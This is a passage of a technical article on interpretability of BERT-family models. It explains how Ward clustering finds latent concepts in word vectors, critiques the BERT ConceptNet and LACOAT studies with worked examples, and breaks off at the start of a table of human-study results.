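Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time until only the desired number, $K$, remain. Dalvi and colleagues chose each merge by Ward's criterion, which keeps the variation inside clusters as small as possible. The variation of a cluster $A$ with mean $\mu_A$ is the sum of its members' squared distances from the mean:

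$$W(A) = \sum_{x \in A} \|x - \mu_A\|^2$$

Merging two clusters replaces two means with one, so the total variation rises. The cost of the merge is the size of that rise:

$$\Delta(A, B) = W(A \cup B) - W(A) - W(B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A| + |B|}\, \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2$$

The sum of squared distances from the points in cluster $A$ to any point $p$ is larger than the sum to their own mean $\mu_A$ by $|A|\,\|\mu_A - p\|^2$, and the same holds for $B$. To get the right-hand side, let $p$ be the merged mean. It lies on the line between $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, at $|B| / (|A| + |B|)$ of the distance from $\mu_A$ and the remaining $|A| / (|A| + |B|)$ from $\mu_B$. Adding the increases for both clusters gives the formula.

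Suppose there are five vectors of one number each: 0, 1, 5, 7 and 12. At each step, the algorithm makes the cheapest merge.

| Step | Merge | Cost | Clusters afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 with 1 | ½ × 1² = 0.5 | {0, 1}, {5}, {7}, {12} |
| 2 | 5 with 7 | ½ × 2² = 2 | {0, 1}, {5, 7}, {12} |
| 3 | {5, 7} with 12 | ⅔ × 6² = 24 | {0, 1}, {5, 7, 12} |
| 4 | {0, 1} with {5, 7, 12} | 6⁄5 × 7.5² = 67.5 | {0, 1, 5, 7, 12} |

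At step 3, the means of {0, 1} and {5, 7} are 5.5 apart, closer than the 6 between {5, 7} and 12. But because both pairs have two members, merging them would increase the within-cluster sum of squares by 1 × 5.5² = 30.25, more than merging {5, 7} with 12 would. The size factor tends to favor adding a stray vector to a group over joining two established groups.

The merges form a tree, with narrow groups at the bottom and broad ones at the top. Choosing $K$ means cutting the tree at some height. Two clusters that would merge directly with each other are siblings, and they are often subdivisions of one category.

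### From five million tokens to 1,000 clusters

Dalvi and colleagues took 250,000 random sentences, about 5 million tokens, from a collection of 2018 news. They kept only words that occurred two to ten times and removed grammatical words such as "the" and "of", which left about 210,000 tokens. They ran the sentences through a case-sensitive version of BERT, averaged the vectors of any word that BERT had split into pieces, and grouped each layer's vectors separately into 1,000 clusters.

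The frequency limit excludes many of the words that motivate this kind of explanation. "Trump" must have occurred far more than ten times in 250,000 news sentences from 2018, so none of its vectors would be in any cluster. The same is probably true of "match", "school" and "book". The study is therefore good evidence about how BERT groups thousands of less common words, but weak evidence about whether it separates the different uses of a common word.

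Dalvi and colleagues discarded so much data to save memory. The algorithm needs the distance between every pair of vectors, and 200,000 vectors form about 20 billion pairs. The distances take up 160 GB at eight bytes each, and with working space the clustering needed about 400 GB. Memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors, so clustering all 5 million tokens would take about 625 times as much, or 250,000 GB.

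They chose 1,000 clusters by trial, to avoid both very large clusters and many clusters with fewer than five different words. Two standard techniques for finding the natural number of clusters, Elbow and Silhouette, gave no reliable answer. This would be expected if many of the vectors form a continuum with denser patches, as the studies of polysemous words suggest.

### What people saw in the clusters

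Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, could read the sentences the words came from, and decided whether the cluster was meaningful. If it was, they named what the words shared. After resolving disagreements, they had judged 243 clusters (87.1%) meaningful and 36 not, and created 174 labels.

The agreement score was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

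$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, 91.7%. The chance agreement $P_e$ is about 79%, because people who answer "yes" most of the time will usually agree by chance. A kappa of 0.61 is usually called "substantial" agreement. However, it compares each annotator with the final consolidated answer, which the annotators' own votes helped shape. If consolidation was by majority vote, two annotators would have agreed with each other on only about 83% of clusters, with a kappa of 0.2 to 0.3.

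Annotators also weren't shown random groups of words for comparison, so it isn't clear how often they would have found something in common by chance. But the average cluster has about 210 tokens and the labels are so specific that chance is very unlikely to explain most of the 87%. The evidence that the clusters mainly reflect meaning is weaker. Of the 174 labels, 152 are semantic and only one is syntactic, but annotators were told to consider semantics first, then syntax, then anything else.

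Some clusters are finer than the categories in any standard set of linguistic tags. For example, two sibling clusters both consist of decimal numbers, but one contains percentages, as in "9.6%", and the other contains amounts of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". A part-of-speech tagger would label all of them as cardinal numbers. Since the digits look alike, the difference between the clusters has to come from context, and a highlight on "9.6" would omit this information.

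Another cluster combines female family roles ("Moms", "Mothers", "Granny", "Aunt") with domestic jobs ("housekeeper", "Maid", "Nanny"). Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT associates these jobs with women, since the sentences often don't mention anyone's gender. One of the sentences is a headline praising welfare staff for "good housekeeping" after they found an error in benefit payments. In a similar example from the paper, "Musa", in a list of footballers booked during a match, falls in a cluster of names from the Arab world, although nothing in the sentence indicates where the player is from.

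The bias is plausible, but the cluster alone doesn't establish it, because mothers, grannies, maids and nannies are also associated with homes and children. If words such as "Dads" and "butler" are in the same cluster, the shared property is probably domestic life. Otherwise, gender is the better explanation. The same ambiguity affects any cluster whose members share two properties, and the label includes only the properties an annotator noticed.

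Annotators also judged that 142 of 187 clusters (75.9%) would still be meaningful if merged with their siblings. For example, a cluster of British rock bands and a cluster of American rock bands would combine into a cluster of rock bands. Most of the boundaries between siblings could therefore be removed and still leave meaningful clusters, and whether those boundaries appear depends largely on the choice of 1,000 clusters.

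### Matches with linguistic categories

To compare all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, Dalvi and colleagues tagged the words automatically. They counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same tag. Part-of-speech tags matched the most clusters, 297 (30%). When they merged these tags into nine broad ones, such as a single tag for all verb forms, the figure rose to 50%.

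The other clusters aren't necessarily meaningless, since annotators found 87% of the clusters they judged meaningful. Some combine two tags, such as a cluster of singular and plural nouns for food and plants. Others share a property that no tag covers, such as being compound words. Some matches may be easy to get, though. The filter removed grammatical words and the most frequent words, so names make up a large share of what remains, and any group of names matches the tags for proper nouns and capital letters.

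Annotating every layer by hand would have been too expensive, so automatic matching also served to compare layers. The kinds of cluster change considerably on the way up:

| Shared property | Matching clusters, last layer | Where such clusters are most common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 297 | Middle and higher layers |
| Capitalisation | 229 | Higher layers |
| Semantic tag, such as month of the year | 96 | Middle and higher layers |
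| WordNet category, such as food | 39 | Embedding and lower layers |
| First word of the sentence | 35 | Last layers |
| Sequence of letters | 20 | Embedding layer |
| Suffix | 5 | Lower-middle layers |

Clusters based on letter sequences dominate in the lowest layers because BERT splits rare words into pieces, and words that share a piece start with similar vectors. Groupings by meaning, such as family relations or directions in space, also match best in the lower layers, while grammatical groupings become more common in the higher layers. RoBERTa and XLNet, another model from 2019, show roughly the same trend.

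The clusters of sentence-opening words are the oddest result. No cluster in the embedding layer depends on position, even though that layer contains explicit information about it, but 35 clusters in the last layer do. A word that opens a sentence may therefore have other opening words as its closest neighbours in the last layer, regardless of its meaning. An explanation based on that layer would show a developer a group of opening words, which is accurate but rarely what the developer wants to know.

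### Why the nearest centroid failed

Dalvi and colleagues also wanted to label new text, which requires a rule for placing a new word in an existing cluster. They tried choosing the cluster whose centroid, the average of its members' vectors, was closest to the new word's vector. They found these assignments inaccurate, which they attribute to the clusters' irregular, non-spherical shapes.

This can happen, for example, with the five numbers from before. Splitting them into two clusters gives {0, 1} and {5, 7, 12}, with centroids of 0.5 and 8. A new vector at 4 is 3.5 from the first centroid and 4 from the second, so it goes to {0, 1}, even though its closest neighbour by far, 5, is in the other cluster. The centroid rule puts the boundary halfway between the averages, even when one cluster is much more spread out.

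Their second attempt was a logistic regression classifier, trained to predict a vector's cluster from the vector itself. It computes a score for each cluster $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot x + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot x + b_j}}$$

Such a classifier, trained on the five numbers, would put the boundary at about 3 and so place the new vector with 5, 7 and 12. The centroid rule is a special case of the same formula, with $w_k = 2c_k$ and $b_k = -\|c_k\|^2$, because the closest centroid $c_k$ is the one with the highest value of $2c_k \cdot x - \|c_k\|^2$. Learning the weights allows the boundaries to shift and tilt to fit the members of each cluster. But the boundaries remain flat, so a cluster that curves around another would still cause errors.

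The classifier reached a precision of 75% on the held-out tenth of the data. That tenth must have consisted of tokens from known clusters, since a classifier can't predict a cluster it wasn't trained on, though Dalvi and colleagues describe it as a tenth of the clusters. To reduce errors, they accepted a prediction only if its probability was at least 0.97. They applied the classifier to 2 million new sentences to produce BERT ConceptNet, a dataset of 997,195 labelled words. If those sentences were as long as the ones in the first batch, they contained about 40 million tokens, so the procedure kept roughly one in forty.

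The strict threshold was possible because the aim was to build a dataset, so researchers could discard any word that was hard to place. A method that explains predictions has to cover whichever word was important. Later researchers have still kept the procedure. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used Ward clustering with a logistic classifier as the baseline for a new method.

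The failure of the centroid rule also points to a problem for methods that use a cluster's average as its concept vector, because that average can lie closer to another cluster's members than to some of its own.

### How fine-tuning changes the clusters

Dalvi and colleagues studied a BERT that had only learned to fill in missing words, whereas most classifiers are fine-tuned. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) clustered word vectors from BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning. ALBERT is a smaller relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer. They made 600 clusters per layer and required 95% of a cluster's words to match.

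After further training, the lower layers kept many of their clusters, but the highest layers kept almost none. Under 5% of the clusters in BERT's final layers matched a part of speech after training on sentiment, compared with over 80% after training on part-of-speech tagging. The clusters in the upper layers therefore depend heavily on the model's most recent training task.

Fine-tuning created a new kind of cluster in the top layers, made up almost entirely of words from sentences with the same label. In the sentiment models, for example, some clusters contained only words from positive reviews. An explanation based on a word's neighbours in the last layer may therefore reflect the label of its sentence more than the word's meaning. This happened for sentiment and hate speech but not for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where single words are weaker clues to the answer.

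Durrani and colleagues then tested whether words from these clusters influence predictions, by adding one word at a time to the start of sentences that the model had assigned to the opposite class. For BERT, words from the five most polarised clusters per class flipped the predicted sentiment in 41% to 45% of cases, depending on the layer and direction. For ALBERT's hate-speech model, words from toxic clusters in the last layer changed the prediction to toxic for 91.5% of non-toxic sentences, while words from non-toxic clusters never changed a toxic prediction to non-toxic.

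These results show that the models rely on individual trigger words, but they are weaker evidence that the models use the clusters. A strongly negative word would push a sentence towards a negative prediction whether or not its vectors grouped with others. Also, a word placed at the front of a new sentence gets a new vector, which may belong to a different cluster. A direct test would have to change the vectors themselves.

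### Cheaper labels and cheaper clusters

Annotating clusters was one bottleneck. In *ConceptX* (2022), Alam, Dalvi and colleagues released the annotation platform behind BERT ConceptNet so that others could label the clusters of their own models. The platform uses a test from *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) to check whether a cluster matches a known linguistic category. If it does, the platform suggests a label, and people label the remaining clusters.

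In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT instead of human annotators to label the clusters. They found its labels accurate and often richer than the human ones. But a language model will nearly always supply a label when asked, even if the words have little in common, so a label isn't evidence that a cluster is meaningful.

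In 2026, Madsen and colleagues used machine labelling on a much larger scale, annotating 1.5 trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts. Their system labels the text directly instead of naming clusters of vectors, so it doesn't have to infer what a group of words has in common. They also ran a human study to check that the concepts made sense to people and weren't just fluent phrases.

Memory was the other bottleneck. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2023) largely removed it by switching to k-means, which starts with $K$ provisional centroids, assigns every vector to the closest one, recomputes the centroids, and repeats until nothing changes. Like Ward's criterion, k-means favors clusters with little internal variation, but it never compares vectors with each other, so it only needs to store the vectors and the centroids.

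They compared the methods on models fine-tuned for tagging, where good clusters should correspond to the tags. One measure was the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same tag, and another was the share of tags that at least one cluster recovers. For part of speech in BERT's last layer:

| Method | Tokens | Clusters matching a tag | Tags recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
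| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| k-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| k-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

On the same data, k-means was at least as good as Ward clustering. It could also handle nearly four times as many tokens, using 14 GB of memory instead of 450 GB and about nine hours of processor time instead of 14. Both methods were scored on agreement with known tags, so the scores don't show which is better at finding unnamed categories. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) replaces clustering with a learned codebook, also to make the procedure scale.

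K-means also avoids the problem of placing new words. Each of its clusters consists of the vectors closest to that cluster's centroid, so the nearest-centroid rule that failed for Ward clusters is correct here. But the result can depend on the starting centroids. For the numbers 0, 1, 5, 7 and 12, k-means can stop at either {0, 1} and {5, 7, 12} or {0, 1, 5} and {7, 12}. Both divisions have a total variation of 26.5, so restarting k-means can't show that one is better.

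### Whether the meaning belongs to the model or the corpus

A coherent cluster might reflect how BERT organises language in general, or it might reflect the texts that someone happened to feed into it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this problem while studying individual neurons, by which they mean single positions in BERT's 768-number vectors. They computed last-layer [CLS] vectors for about 625,000 sentences from four corpora. For each neuron, they then read the ten sentences in each corpus with the highest values. The results for neuron 221 include:

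| Corpus | Common theme of the top sentences |
| --- | --- |
| Questions from Quora | Asking what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Opening with the date of an event |
| Novels | Taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who looked only at Quora would have concluded that neuron 221 detects questions about songs. This neuron wasn't unusual, since annotators found an average of 2.5 different themes per neuron across the corpora. They found themes about as often for random directions in the space (82%) as for neurons (80%), compared with 14% for random sets of sentences.

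Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each corpus. Second, neighbouring vectors tend to be similar in meaning, so almost any extreme corner of the space contains sentences with a common theme. Third, the annotators differed greatly in how readily they found patterns, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per set of sentences and another 1.6.

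They also looked for directions with a stable meaning by checking whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend within a single corpus, and 1.9% did across all four. That is far more than chance would produce, so BERT has some directions that keep their meaning, but a direction found in one corpus usually doesn't.

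This result doesn't transfer directly to latent concepts, because the experiments used sentence vectors and directions rather than word vectors and clusters. Bolukbasi and colleagues list word vectors as something still to test. Clusters are safer in one respect, because they are supposed to capture the similarity between neighbouring vectors that creates the illusion for directions. The distance between two vectors also depends only on the model and the two sentences, not on the rest of the corpus.

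The boundaries of the clusters depend on the rest of the corpus. Ward clustering divided 0, 1, 5, 7 and 12 into {0, 1} and {5, 7, 12}. If the corpus contained one more text, with a vector at 13, the algorithm would pair 12 with 13 early on. Joining {5, 7} to that pair would increase the within-cluster sum of squares by 42.25, while joining it to {0, 1} would increase it by only 30.25, so the two final clusters would be {0, 1, 5, 7} and {12, 13}. The vectors 5 and 7 would change groups without moving, and someone who had labelled 5 by what it shares with 12 would now label it by what it shares with 0.

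The clusters depend on the corpus as well as on BERT. BERT places percentages close to one another, but they form a separate cluster only if the corpus contains many of them, as news does. The labels in BERT ConceptNet include cricket, ice hockey and characters from *Game of Thrones*, which one would hardly expect from a corpus of legal contracts.

Hawasly and colleagues give some direct evidence of how much the choice of words matters. They clustered vectors from layer 20 of Llama 2 twice, once with all the words and once without those that occurred fewer than five times or more than 1,000 times. The filter removed half the data, and the share of part-of-speech tags that the clusters recovered fell from 56% to 29%. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because some tags consist mostly of very frequent words. But the loss means that a concept's absence from the clusters isn't evidence that the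 model lacks it.

No one seems to have published a direct reply to Bolukbasi and colleagues. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) raises a related concern about clustering. It reports that a model simplified by clustering its vectors can behave like the original on the training data but diverge from it on other kinds of data.

The risk is smaller for LACOAT than for a general study of BERT, because LACOAT clusters the vectors of the classifier's own training texts, and its clusters only need to describe that domain. Problems arise when the classifier receives a different kind of text, because LACOAT assigns every new word to an existing cluster, even if none fits. One can check for this by adding a sample of the new texts, clustering again, and seeing whether the important words keep the same neighbours.

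## How LACOAT explains a prediction

One way to explain a prediction is to show the training examples whose vectors lie closest to the new input's. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, did this for BERT and RoBERTa models that read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They stored the last-layer [CLS] vector of every training pair and rescaled the vectors so that each position had the same average and spread. For a new pair, they looked up the $k$ closest stored vectors and gave the one at squared distance $d_i$ the weight

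$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-d_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With $T = 1$, two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and with $T = 4$ they get 0.56 and 0.44. Adding up the weights for each label gives a prediction. Rajani and colleagues used this prediction in place of the model's own when the model's confidence was low.

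In one example, a BERT trained on 1,666 sentence pairs was given a sentence saying that a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt had jumped into the air. It wrongly predicted that "A man's feet are not touching the ground" contradicted this. None of the four closest training pairs involved jumping, but all mentioned the colours of people's clothes and had the label "contradiction". BERT had apparently learned to associate colour words with contradiction. A saliency method also ranked the colour words as important, but these training pairs suggested why they were.

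To test whether the retrieved examples mattered, Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training pairs that came up most often as neighbours and retrained the model. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed random pairs. The frequently retrieved pairs were therefore important to training overall, but this doesn't show that any particular neighbour caused a particular prediction.

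NxPlain, a web tool that Dalvi and colleagues released in 2023, shows the clusters of salient words instead of individual neighbours. Where it can, it matches the clusters to known categories such as months or comparative adjectives. LACOAT keeps the clustering and the saliency scores. It adds a classifier that assigns words from new sentences to clusters, and a language model that describes the result in a sentence or two.

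### The four modules

Yu and colleagues divide LACOAT into four modules. ConceptDiscoverer runs once for each model and layer, and the other three run for each prediction.

ConceptDiscoverer computes contextual representations of the words in the training texts and groups these representations with Ward clustering. If the model splits a word into pieces, ConceptDiscoverer averages the vectors of the pieces. Ward clustering needs a lot of memory, so Yu and colleagues drop words that occur fewer than five times and keep 20 random occurrences of each remaining word. When the task is to classify whole texts, they also keep every [CLS] token, so a cluster can contain words, [CLS] tokens or both.

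| Task | Texts used for clustering | Texts used for fine-tuning | Clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 36,557 | 36,557 | 600 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 13,878 | 13,878 | 400 |
| Toxicity of comments | 9,000 | 159,570 | 600 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9,000 | 393,000 | 400 |

For toxicity, the clusters cover only about 6% of the classifier's training comments. This sample can't be much smaller, since the clusters became sparse and incoherent when Yu and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 texts.

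The frequency filter is nearly the reverse of the one in the original study of BERT's clusters, which kept only words that occurred two to ten times. A common word such as "trump" is now included, but only 20 of its uses are clustered. Yu and colleagues justify this limit by assuming that no word has more than 20 facets. But a random sample of 20 uses can easily miss a facet even if the word has only two. If a facet accounts for 5% of a word's uses, the chance that the sample misses it is about $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If it accounts for 1%, the chance is 82%.

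The card-game verb "trump" could therefore be missing from a collection of political comments. A new sentence that uses it might still be assigned to a cluster of similar verbs such as "beat", because a cluster can contain many different words. The problem is worse for a rare facet with no close synonyms.

PredictionAttributor finds the salient tokens by applying integrated gradients to the vectors at the chosen layer, with an all-zero baseline and 500 steps. If $a_{(1)}$ is the highest score, $a_{(2)}$ the next highest and so on, it keeps the smallest number of tokens $m$ that together hold half of the total:

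$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_{(i)} \;\geq\; 0.5 \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{(i)}$$

The number of tokens kept depends on the sentence. If one token has 60% of the total, the rule keeps only that token, but if ten tokens have 10% each, it keeps five. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) uses the same rule for program code.

The published description leaves open how to handle negative scores, which belong to tokens that count against the prediction. Implementers could drop these scores before calculating the total, or use absolute values so that a word that counts strongly against the prediction also gets an explanation.

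ConceptMapper places each salient token in a cluster. It is a logistic regression classifier like the one in the study of BERT. Its training data are the vectors $x_i$ that ConceptDiscoverer clustered, each with its cluster number $y_i$ as the label. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \lambda \sum_k \|w_k\|^2$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to cluster $k$, and $w_k$ is that cluster's list of weights. The first term rewards a high probability for the correct cluster. The second keeps the weights small, which reduces overfitting. Yu and colleagues held out a tenth of the vectors to measure accuracy, then trained the final version on all of them.

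For a model with 768-number vectors and 400 clusters, placing one token in a cluster takes about 307,000 multiplications, which is negligible next to the 500 passes through the whole model that integrated gradients needs.

The cluster with the highest probability becomes the explanation, however low that probability is. LACOAT has no cut-off like the 0.97 for BERT ConceptNet.

PlausiFyer turns the cluster into text by giving ChatGPT the input sentence along with the cluster's words, or with sentences if the cluster consists of [CLS] tokens. It prompts ChatGPT to find any semantic, structural, lexical or topical relation between them and concisely summarize the most prominent one. Yu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the output nearly repeatable.

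The prompt leaves out the model's prediction because, when it was included, ChatGPT related the sentence and the cluster to the predicted label whether or not the label was correct. Leaving it out removes that bias, but ChatGPT still has no access to the classifier's vectors, so it can describe what the texts have in common but cannot determine which of those properties brought the vectors together.

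### An invented example

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The stunts are sick but the plot drags" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The sentence, clusters and numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to know how the model treated the words at layer 6, where ConceptDiscoverer has already clustered the training vectors.

At the all-zero baseline the probability is 0.50, so the scores from integrated gradients have to add up to 0.28. Leaving out [CLS] and punctuation, they are:

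| The | stunts | are | sick | but | the | plot | drags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.32 |

If the developer ignores negative scores, the total is 0.64 and half of it is 0.32. "Sick" has 0.40, so it is the only salient word. With absolute values, the total is 1.00 and half of it is 0.50, so "drags" is needed too. The explanation would also cover the main word that counted against the prediction, which seems more useful for a review with mixed opinions. The rest of the example uses "sick".

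ConceptMapper takes the layer-6 vector for "sick" and computes a score for each cluster. With only three clusters, the result might be:

| Cluster | Some of its words | Score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | ill, feverish, injured | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| B | wicked, insane, killer | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| C | vile, gross, revolting | 1.0 | 0.16 |

The probability for B is $e^{2.5} / (e^{0.5} + e^{2.5} + e^{1.0})$, or 12.2 divided by 16.5. LACOAT therefore assigns "sick" to cluster B. PlausiFyer sends ChatGPT the sentence, with "sick" marked, and the words in cluster B. ChatGPT might reply that the marked word and the listed words are all slang for strong approval.

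A saliency map would only have highlighted "sick", which could worry a developer who expects the word to be negative. The cluster suggests that the model represented it as slang praise. If LACOAT had assigned the word to cluster C instead, the positive prediction would be harder to understand, and the developer would have a reason to investigate. But the final explanation doesn't include the probabilities, so it would look the same if cluster B had a probability of 0.36 and the other two had 0.34 and 0.30, which would make slang praise barely more likely than either of the other uses.

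### From words to sentences

The layer determines what kind of explanation LACOAT gives. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a negative film review and a RoBERTa sentiment model. At layer 0, the most salient word is "worst", and its cluster contains comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative. At layer 6, the cluster for the most salient word consists of negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the most salient token is [CLS], and its cluster consists of [CLS] tokens from similar reviews. Yu and colleagues pick five of these tokens at random and display the sentences they came from.

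Yu and colleagues describe this as the evolution of concepts through the network, in which the clusters gradually match the sentence's sentiment better. Part of the change occurs because layer 0 consists of the embeddings, so a cluster there can't distinguish two uses of one word. In another of their examples, the layer-0 cluster contains forms of the verb "sit" that don't match how the input sentence uses the word.

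The switch to [CLS] at layer 12 happens because the classifier's output layer reads only the final [CLS] vector. If $z_{\mathrm{CLS}}$ is that vector and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the final vectors of the other tokens, then

$$f(z_{\mathrm{CLS}}, z_1, \dots, z_n) = g(z_{\mathrm{CLS}}), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = 0$$

Changing any other token's vector at the last layer has no effect on the output, so each of those tokens gets a score of exactly zero and [CLS] gets the whole total. Leaving out PredictionAttributor at this layer would give the same result. At layer 6 the other tokens can still have scores above zero, because attention in the remaining layers carries information from them to [CLS].

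In part-of-speech tagging, the model predicts each tag from the final vector of the word itself, so that word is the salient token and its last-layer cluster describes a facet of the word. In sentence classification, last-layer explanations are usually sets of similar sentences, and only the intermediate layers can show how the model represented a particular word in context. A developer who wants to know whether a toxicity classifier treated "trump" as a verb or a surname would therefore need an explanation from an intermediate layer.

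Yu and colleagues nevertheless concentrate on the last layer, because they found that its clusters fit the input and the prediction best. Some of that fit is expected, because fine-tuning for sentiment creates single-label clusters in the top layers, and a cluster of positive reviews will look like a good match for a positive prediction.

A better argument for [CLS] is that it can't be the wrong token. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, partly by the same researchers, argues that when the explained vector is the one driving the prediction, its cluster corresponds to the meaning behind that prediction. Using [CLS] avoids doubts about whether integrated gradients picks the right words.

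However, the classifier may use only part of the [CLS] vector. In the simplest case, the output layer computes a weighted sum $w \cdot z + b$, so moving $z$ at right angles to $w$ does not change the output. If the vectors differ by film genre in one of those directions, the clusters may separate reviews of horror films from reviews of comedies even though genre has no effect on the prediction. The developer would then see five reviews of horror films and might wrongly conclude that the genre mattered.

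Last-layer explanations for sentence classifiers resemble what Rajani and colleagues did four years earlier with the same [CLS] vectors. They retrieved the nearest training examples, while LACOAT finds a cluster and displays five random members. The 13,878 training sentences for sentiment have one [CLS] token each and share at most 400 clusters, so a cluster with any [CLS] tokens contains at least 35 of them on average, and the five displayed may not include the closest. But a developer can examine and name a cluster once because it is fixed, whereas a list of neighbours is different for every input.

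Decoder models need a different token in place of [CLS]. For Llama 2, Yu and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, because only that token can draw on the whole prompt. They clustered only these last tokens, into 400 groups for sentiment and 200 for toxicity, so their explanations for Llama 2 are never about the facet of a word. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* instead averages the vectors of all the tokens, and this average may contain different information from a classification token.

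### Explanations of correct and incorrect predictions

For a positive review that BERT classified correctly, the cluster contained other positive reviews. PlausiFyer summarised them as praising different aspects of a film and its actors. This is accurate, but it would fit most positive sentences in film reviews, so it adds little to the label. The explanation was similarly uninformative when a RoBERTa model correctly identified a contradiction between two sentences. PlausiFyer described the pairs in the cluster as having "semantic incongruity", which is close to a definition of contradiction. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned what the label means, but they acknowledge that explanations for this task sometimes don't make the reason for a prediction clear.

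The incorrect predictions are more informative. In one example, BERT classified a negative review as positive. The cluster contained both positive and negative reviews, with phrases such as "manages to charm" and "never quite lives up to its promise", and PlausiFyer found no clear relation between them and the input. Yu and colleagues suggest that an expert could treat a mixed cluster like this as a sign that the prediction might be wrong. That seems reasonable, because the review's vector lies among sentences with both labels. The classifier's own probability might reveal the same errors without extra computation, so it would be worth checking whether mixed clusters catch errors that a low probability misses.

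Yu and colleagues then used TextAttack, a tool that looks for small changes in wording that change a prediction. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" made BERT classify the review correctly as negative. The review's new cluster consisted of criticisms of films, and PlausiFyer described them as such. (One caption in the appendix gives the review's correct label as positive, but the rest of the example only makes sense if it is negative.)

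The change of cluster is weak evidence for the method. At the last layer, the prediction and the cluster both depend on the [CLS] vector. An edit that moves this vector across the boundary between positive and negative will probably also move it to a different cluster, whatever the clusters represent.

The edit may reveal more about the error. The review contained the phrase "laughing stock", and Yu and colleagues suspect that BERT hadn't learned what it implies. BERT may have treated "laughing" as a sign of an enjoyable film. LACOAT is supposed to expose this kind of mistake about how a word is used, but the last-layer explanation consists of whole sentences and can't show it. The cluster for "laughing" at a middle layer could show it, for example by placing the word with "hilarious" and "funny" instead of with insults.

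In one example, a RoBERTa model flagged a harmless comment as toxic. The comment contained religious and cultural terms and expressed positive emotion. The cluster contained many insults and slurs, and PlausiFyer linked both the comment and the cluster to religion and culture. Yu and colleagues hypothesise that the model learned to associate religious and cultural content with toxicity because the two often occurred together in its training data. A saliency map might have highlighted a religious term, but it wouldn't have shown the insults that the model grouped with it. One could test the hypothesis by replacing the religious terms with neutral ones and checking whether the model still flags the comment.

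The clusters can also point to errors in the data. The model classified one review that criticised a film as negative, but the dataset labelled it positive. The cluster consisted of similar criticisms, so Yu and colleagues concluded that the label was wrong. Rajani and colleagues had similarly found mislabelled examples by looking at the neighbours of inputs that their models got wrong.

In one of the tagging examples, the model tagged "deputy" as a noun where it was an adjective. The cluster mixed nouns and adjectives, which suggests that the model didn't separate the two well in this case. But PlausiFyer wrongly described all the words as nouns. A developer who read only that summary would have missed the likely reason for the model's error, so it is safer to look at the cluster as well.

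### Comparing two models

LACOAT can also compare models that make the same prediction. Yu and colleagues gave identical inputs to RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on the same data, and both predicted the correct label. RoBERTa's cluster was small and consisted mostly of units of measurement, while XLM-RoBERTa's was large and varied, with many words from finance and economics. Accuracy figures and saliency scores would not have shown this difference.

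The difference could come from the models or from the clustering. Each model's vectors are grouped into a fixed number of clusters. Even if the two models arrange these words similarly, Ward's method may separate units of measurement from other financial words in one model and leave them together in the other. The tree of merges can help distinguish these possibilities. If RoBERTa's units of measurement would merge next with words from finance, the models are more alike than they appear from the two clusters. If they would merge with something unrelated, such as ages or distances, the models probably organise these words differently.

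## What the tests of LACOAT found

LACOAT's developers picked the examples of its explanations, so the examples don't show how well it usually works. Yu and colleagues ran two studies with human annotators and checked the modules one at a time. They also removed concepts from a model's vectors to see whether its predictions changed.

### Whether the explanations helped people

In the first study, four annotators judged explanations for 50 predictions by answering five questions about each. (The paper's appendix mentions 100 samples and three annotators, but the published counts add up to 50.) Yu and colleagues combined the yes/no answers by majority vote and averaged the others.

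| Question | Answers | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
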